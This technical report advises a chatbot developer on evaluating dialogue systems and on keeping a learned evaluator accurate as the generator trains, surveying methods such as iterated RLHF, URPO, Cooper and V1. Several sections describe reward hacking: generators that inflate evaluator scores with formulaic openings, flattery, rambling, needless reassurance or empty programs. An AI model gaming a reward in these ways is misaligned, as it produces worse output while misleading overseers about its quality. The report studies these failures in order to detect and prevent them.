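If D truly wins 60% of decided comparisons, the numerator is $0.98 + 0.412 = 1.392$. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194 decided comparisons. In DuSinc's comparison of single replies, 52% were ties. At that rate, only 48% of contexts would produce a winner, so the test needs $194 / 0.48$, or 405 contexts.

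| D's true share of decided comparisons | Decided comparisons needed | Contexts needed with 52% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85 | 178 |
| 60% | 194 | 405 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,632 |

Detecting an advantage of 5 percentage points requires four times as many contexts as detecting one of 10. A sensible target is 60%, because a much smaller advantage would hardly justify choosing one design over the other. Diamante's test set has 500 conversations, so the developer can take one context from each of 405 and avoid counting similar turns twice. If the developer plans all four comparisons and corrects for the added risk of false positives, the number rises to about 570.

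#### Who should judge, and how to analyse the results

Each context needs several raters, and each rater should judge only a small part of the total. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that tests give p-values that are too low when they ignore that the same people judge many items. On one set of conversations with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 without tracking raters and 0.045 with tracking. They recommend more raters per item than the usual three to five.

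Five raters for each of the 405 contexts would give 2,025 judgments, or about 20 each for 100 people. Smith and colleagues' workers took a little over a minute to compare two conversations. At that speed, all the judgments would take about 38 hours, though single replies should be quicker to compare. The developer should record an ID for each rater and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of both contexts and raters from the data. If a language model is to replace some of the raters, *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends first checking it against people on at least 100 items.

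Side-by-side comparisons make reply length very noticeable. Smith and colleagues' workers preferred BlenderBot to a version that wrote shorter replies in 77% of side-by-side comparisons of whole conversations, but BlenderBot's win rate was only 58% when the two were rated separately. The developer should therefore report reply lengths and check whether the winner still wins among pairs of similar length.

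#### Conversations, safety and diversity

Single replies can't reveal contradictions or repetition across a conversation, so the two best systems should also talk to people. In Smith and colleagues' study, choosing between two replies on every turn best detected the effect of fine-tuning on dialogue, while comparing whole conversations was better at revealing differences in length. Using both methods is worthwhile if the budget allows. The developer should run the two systems over the same days and exclude opening greetings from the analysis, since they rarely show which model is better.

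To compare systems on safety, testers should write their prompts before seeing any system's replies. If they need to adapt to the replies, they should attack every system for the same amount of time without knowing which one they are talking to. Every system should then answer every prompt, including prompts on which none of them failed.

To measure diversity, the developer can take an equal number of words from each system, across several hundred conversations, and count how often the most common phrases recur. The developer can also compare the evaluators in C and D without raters, by having both rank the candidates on turns where the annotator selected one unchanged. McNemar's test, which uses only the turns where exactly one evaluator is right, can then show whether either is reliably better.

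## Keeping the evaluator accurate as the generator changes

An evaluator learns from replies that one version of a generator wrote. As training continues, the generator writes different replies. An evaluator that stays fixed becomes less accurate because it has to score text unlike the replies in its training pairs.

Diamante has a mild form of this problem, because its evaluator learned from PLATO-XL's candidates but ranks those of the trained network. The gap is probably small, since training was short and did not optimise the generator for high scores. Reinforcement learning does, so the generator moves towards replies that the evaluator overrates. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that the evaluator's training replies come from the initial model and mostly deserve low scores. The evaluator is therefore least reliable at high scores, which are what the generator is trained to achieve.

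Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed this in dialogue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a frozen evaluator built on clinical psychologists' choices as the reward. The evaluator's score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the model's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then averaged 3.39 over the last 50 steps. Communication quality dropped the most, from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

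The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, and an evaluator that scores each reply separately can't detect that most of the others begin the same way. When the team trained a model to write short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

### Collecting new choices in rounds

The simplest remedy is to ask people again:

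1. The current generator writes new candidates.
2. Annotators choose among them.
3. The developer retrains the evaluator on the new choices together with the old ones.
4. The generator trains against the new evaluator for a limited time, and the cycle repeats.

This is iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback. *RLHF Deciphered* describes it as effective but expensive and slow. Meta followed this pattern for Llama 2, collecting comparisons in weekly batches.

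Diamante's interface suits the method well, because the developer only has to load the new generator into it. The developer could instead skip the annotators and pair their old replies with new samples from the generator, as the DuSinc experiment did, but this works only while the human reply is nearly always better. Diamante's reranked replies already scored slightly above the annotators' own for engagingness, so by a second round many of these pairs could have the wrong reply marked as better.

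Annotators also need to see the replies that the evaluator overrates. Suppose these make up 1% of the generator's output. A list of seven random candidates then has about a 7% chance of including at least one. If the generator writes 20 candidates and the interface shows the three with the highest scores plus four random ones, the chance rises to at least 18%. Each time an annotator passes over one of these replies, that choice helps correct the evaluator's error.

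*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated rounds of training in AlpacaFarm, a test environment that simulates human preferences. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the evaluators came closer to the true preferences. But with some ways of choosing each round's starting generator, the generator often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A developer should therefore keep a copy of the generator from before each round, since a better evaluator may not repair a generator that is already over-optimised.

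### URPO: one model that writes and ranks

People can't supply new choices at every training step. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from Diamante's, keep the evaluator up to date in *URPO* by using one model as both generator and evaluator. They use the term "competence mismatch" for the problem with a frozen evaluator, which doesn't improve as the generator does.

URPO doesn't add a score layer. The model writes its scores as text, and training mixes three kinds of task:

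- **Ranking:** The model reads a question with several replies and writes a score for each. Its reward depends on how well the scores match a known ranking, which comes from people or from other AI models.
- **Reasoning:** The model solves a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks the answer.
- **Open-ended requests:** The model writes eight replies to a request, then reads all eight in one prompt and scores them. These scores become the rewards for the replies.

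All three tasks use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for one prompt, then makes those with rewards above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. The first 100 steps leave out the open-ended requests, so the model learns to judge before its judgments are used as rewards. URPO has no drift penalty.

#### Rewarding a ranking with Kendall's tau

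The reward for ranking is Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings pair by pair. For $N$ replies with model scores $s_i$ and known ranks $g_i$, where a higher number means a better reply, it is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

Each pair contributes 1 if the model orders it correctly, -1 if it reverses the order, and 0 if it gives both replies the same score. The fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs.

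Suppose people ranked four replies A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the model gives them scores of 8, 6, 7 and 3. It orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses B and C, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. If it had scored B and C equally, the reward would have been $5/6 \approx 0.83$. The reward is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a completely reversed one.

Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so 8, 7, 6 and 3 get the same reward as 10, 9, 2 and 1. But when the model scores its own replies, the size of each gap affects how strongly training favours one reply over another. The model doesn't learn from the preference data how large those gaps should be.

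#### Results and data mixtures

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, "separate evaluator" means a frozen model that Lu, Wang and colleagues trained to write scores in the same format. AlpacaEval and the mathematics average measure the generator, while RewardBench measures the evaluator. The ratios give the shares of ranking, reasoning and open-ended data.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Mathematics average | RewardBench |
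|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| Separate evaluator | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |
| URPO, 1:1:1 | 44.84 | 35.66 | not reported |
| URPO, 1:1:0 (no open-ended requests) | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| URPO, 1:0:1 (no reasoning) | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| URPO, 0:1:1 (no ranking) | not reported | not reported | 62.39 |

The two best results, 44.84 on AlpacaEval and 85.15 on RewardBench, come from different models. The model that scored 85.15 never trained on rewards it had given itself, and it was much worse at following instructions than the other. Its accuracy as a judge therefore can't come from judging its own improving replies. A likelier explanation is that it trained on reasoning data, which the separate evaluator did not.

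The last row is the most relevant to evaluator drift. When trained without preference data, the model scored only about five points higher on RewardBench than the untrained model. Lu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a base model can't become a reliable judge from its own rewards alone.

The gain on AlpacaEval also appeared with two other models. The scores were 39.25 against 36.77 for Qwen3-8B, and 41.49 against 36.15 for a version of Llama 3.1 with extra reasoning training. Training the ordinary Llama 3.1 was unstable. None of these experiments tested URPO with a frozen judge, so part of the gain may come from teaching one network both tasks rather than from keeping the judge current.

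### Cooper: updating a separate evaluator at every step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *COOPER* because they trained against the same evaluator with and without updating it. The generator solves mathematics problems with known answers. The evaluator is a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads the problem, the reference answer and the generator's solution.

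Each step updates the generator, then the evaluator. The generator writes 16 solutions, the evaluator scores them, and GRPO updates the generator. A rule-based program then finds a solution whose final answer matches the reference. Another language model rewrites that solution to reach a wrong answer, and the program checks the result. The evaluator then trains on the correct and altered solutions as a preference pair, using the ordinary preference loss.

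The program supplies only the correct solutions because nearly all the solutions it accepts are correct, but it also rejects many correct ones. In a test on labelled solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, or 96%. But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions, or 63%. It often rejected the others because it couldn't find an answer in an unusual format. Using its rejections as examples of wrong solutions would have taught the evaluator to penalise correct ones.

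The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Rule-based program | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Frozen evaluator | 38.91% | 24.80% |
| Cooper | 58.02% | 42.69% |

Cooper's widely quoted gain of 0.54 percentage points is relative to training with the rule-based program. Cooper leads the frozen evaluator by about 19 points, according to the reported averages. That lead may be larger, because the frozen evaluator's five listed scores for Qwen average 29.17%, not the reported 38.91%.

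With the frozen evaluator, the average reward rose close to its maximum of 1.0 around step 120, while the generator's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. With Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5. Yet the two evaluators were almost equally accurate on a fixed set of labelled solutions. Cooper's stayed near 89.7% throughout training, and the frozen one scored 89.42%. A good score on a fixed benchmark therefore doesn't show that an evaluator can withstand a generator trained to raise the scores it gives.

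The updates prevented a collapse, but the finished system was only slightly better than the program that supplied its correct examples. No such program exists for chat, so a developer can't fall back on rules if the evaluator fails.

### More comparisons of updated and frozen evaluators

Two papers from 2026 update the evaluator without using known correct answers. Both use one network to write and judge solutions, and provisionally treat the most common answer among many samples as correct.

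*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the network check solutions that reach the most common answer, and drops the problem from training unless more than half pass. The evaluator learns to accept the most common answer and reject the least common one. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) varies the procedure with the level of agreement among samples. When at least 60% agree, the evaluator learns from the most common answer. When fewer than 40% agree, the evaluator helps choose the answer. Between those levels, the system doesn't consult the evaluator.

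Both papers also tested a version that left the evaluator out of training.

| Paper and test | Updated evaluator | Frozen evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, MATH500, first attempt | 69.0% | 64.6% |
| MATH500, after a chance to revise | 71.9% | 64.6% |
| GPQA science questions, first attempt | 32.9% | 29.1% |
| Li, Shan and colleagues, AIME 2025, one attempt | 18.2% | 9.8% |
| AIME 2025, any of 16 attempts | 47.0% | 28.8% |

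On MATH500, the frozen evaluator gave no benefit over training on the most common answer without an evaluator, which reached 65.1%. On AIME 2025, training with a frozen evaluator reduced the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts from 31.6% to 28.8%. The frozen evaluator's error rate rose above 35% as the generator changed. The AIME figures need some caution because the competition has only 30 problems a year, so the difference between 18.2% and 9.8% is two or three problems.

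*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training the evaluator on current data with training it on old data, rather than freezing it. The same model writes programs and scores them in pairs, giving each a score from 1 to 10, and hidden tests determine which programs are correct. One version learned to judge using the programs it was currently writing, while the other used programs that the starting model had written before training. The first version did better on all three programming benchmarks, though the paper presents this result only as a chart.

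In Singh and colleagues' other comparisons, learning both to write and to judge raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points over learning only to write. When each model chose the best of 16 programs, comparing them in pairs beat scoring them one at a time by 6.5 to 7.3 points. These figures support joint training and pairwise comparison, but they don't measure the benefit of current data.

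### When a frozen evaluator does no harm

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used a frozen evaluator to improve a generator. The generator was an 8-billion-parameter model that had stopped benefiting from ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. During further training, the evaluator wrote feedback on each attempt, and the generator revised its solution. First-attempt accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on somewhat easier ones, even though the generator makes its first attempt before receiving any feedback. The same amount of extra training without feedback brought no improvement.

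Freezing the evaluator was safe here because it only provided feedback. The reward came from checking the final solution against the true answer, so a wrong solution earned nothing extra if the evaluator approved it. In Cooper's frozen version, by contrast, the evaluator's score was the reward.

Wu and Raghunathan's evaluator was also fairly up to date with the generator. It had learned from the generator's own attempts, with reference solutions as a guide, and they ran only one round of this training. Its advice could still become less useful over many rounds.

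Diamante lies between these cases because its evaluator selects replies but doesn't train the generator. A frozen evaluator is therefore safer in Diamante than in reinforcement learning, unless the developer distils the selected replies into the generator.

### Why the evaluator needs an outside anchor

Updating an evaluator helps only if the new training data contains information that the evaluator lacks. Suppose an evaluator scores a flattering reply 0.2 higher than a plain one, which corresponds to a predicted 55% chance that people prefer it. If the system uses this score to label the flattering reply as the winner and trains the evaluator on the pair, the preference loss widens the gap. Repeating this can make the evaluator nearly certain, although nobody has expressed a preference. A generator trained on these scores then writes more flattery, which increases its agreement with the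 evaluator.

Pan and colleagues measured a similar effect when a model trained only on its most common answers. At first, about 95% of its rewards were right, partly because a wrong answer still correctly gets a low reward when it differs from a wrong majority. Training made the samples more alike, so they increasingly shared mistakes, and reward accuracy fell to about 80%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a generator and evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a form of cheating that is harder to notice.

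An anchor is a source of information that training can't change to suit the model.

| System | What anchors the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Repeated collection | New human choices |
| URPO | Existing rankings by people and other AI models, plus checked reasoning answers |
| Cooper | Reference answers and a rule-based program |
| V1 | Hidden tests that run each program |
| Self-Trained Verification | Reference solutions and true answers |
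| CoVerRL and the verification-gap method | No outside labels, only agreement among the model's own samples |

The majority vote in the last row works in mathematics because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones. In chat, it would favour the dull replies that Diamante is meant to avoid.

URPO's anchor is also limited because its rankings cover a fixed collection of replies. They teach the model to judge in general, but only fresh annotator choices on current candidates can correct its mistakes about new kinds of reply.

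#### Failures that occur despite an anchor

V1 got correct labels from hidden tests, but Singh and colleagues still found two ways joint training could fail. In the first, the evaluator gave every program a middling score, which was never badly wrong but didn't separate good programs from bad ones. They solved this by giving a reward only when the score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was within 0.2 of the correct label. A score of 0.5 then gets no reward, while a score of 0.9 for a correct program gets a reward of 0.9.

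In the second failure, the generator wrote empty programs. The evaluator could easily classify these as wrong, so the shared network earned a high reward for judging its own useless programs. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the evaluator only on pairs with at least one correct program.

Unbalanced examples can also ruin an evaluator. Pan and colleagues tested a related method that didn't balance right and wrong solutions, and its evaluator learned to reject almost everything. The generator's accuracy after revision fell from around 45% to nearly zero. CoVerRL avoids this by using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Diamante's preference loss partly protects against these failures, because every pair has a preferred response and an evaluator that gives everything the same score can't rank the pair correctly.

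### Evidence from open-ended dialogue

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code because a program can check those answers immediately. Fewer experiments cover open-ended tasks, and they mostly revise the reward without collecting new human choices.

Baldo and colleagues kept their counselling evaluator frozen but added penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the evaluator appears to reward. It can add a description of one new habit to a list, and a smaller model checks every reply against that list. If a reply shows $k$ of the habits, its reward is

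$$\text{reward} = s(c,r) - 0.5k$$

A reply that scores 1.4 but has two of these habits drops to 0.4, so it loses to a reply that scores 0.9 and has none of them. A habit comes off the list when it no longer appears in the sampled replies.

The penalties raised the average MindEval score over the last 50 steps from 3.39 to 3.84, above the peak of 3.69 without them. The evaluator's own score was lower with penalties (0.92 versus 1.00). Replies beginning with "Okay" kept spreading until a penalty covered them explicitly, so the method corrects habits only after they appear. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the evaluator on the habits they had found, but this alone didn't prevent exploitation, which suggests that a single update isn't enough.

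*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for writing and roleplay, using a language model to score its replies against written criteria. When the scoring system stayed fixed, later replies received such similar scores that the model had little to learn from. EvoRS therefore reviews the system every five steps, tests possible changes on the same recent replies, and keeps the old version if none is better. The trained model scored 2.1 points higher than the starting model in writing and 4.8 points higher in roleplay, and three model judges all rated it above the alternatives. Models supplied both the rewards and the final verdicts, so the result doesn't show that people would agree.

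*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternately trains a generator and a separate evaluator on general instructions. The generator outperformed models trained with several existing methods, including DPO, on AlpacaEval 2 and another instruction benchmark. According to the paper, over-optimisation may still occur if the rounds continue indefinitely.

Generators can exploit the reward in dialogue as well as in mathematics, so the reward has to change as the generator does. Chat systems can't update the reward from human choices as often as Cooper updates its own, because people can't label new replies at every step. A realistic compromise is to collect human choices between training runs and use automatic penalties during them. Nobody has yet tested this combination on a system like Diamante, so the best interval between collections is unknown.

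### Warning signs

Every developer who trains against an evaluator should set aside some judgments that never enter training. The clearest warning is a rising preference score when people don't prefer the new replies to the old ones in blind comparisons. Several cheaper signs can appear between those tests:

- **A habit spreads.** Counting the most common openings and phrases would have revealed the counsellor's "Okay" long before it reached 60%.
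- **Scores bunch together.** Cooper's frozen evaluator gave nearly everything the top score. Diamante's scores have no maximum, so a developer should track the spread among candidates for the same context.
- **Replies become similar in length.** In Li, Shan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the standard deviation of length settled at 400–650 tokens before the chance of solving a problem in several attempts fell. In a comparison run with true answers, it stayed at 800–1,500. Chat replies are much shorter, so the developer needs a baseline from the starting generator.
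- **A second evaluator disagrees.** *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models that earned high scores from a small judge with rambling replies, repeated turns and needless reassurance. All these tricks worked less well on a stronger judge that took no part in training. Blocking the simpler tricks led to new ones, so a developer shouldn't assume that the first fix is the last.

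The developer should also check how often the evaluator agrees with annotators on the current generator's candidates. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 comparisons before the generator changes and 350 after, for 80% power at the 5% significance level. Agreement may fall because the evaluator has become less accurate or because the candidates have become equally good, as happened with Llama 2. If two annotators still agree with each other as often as before, the evaluator has probably become less accurate. The developer should then stop training, return to the last generator that people preferred, and collect choices on the replies that the evaluator misjudged.
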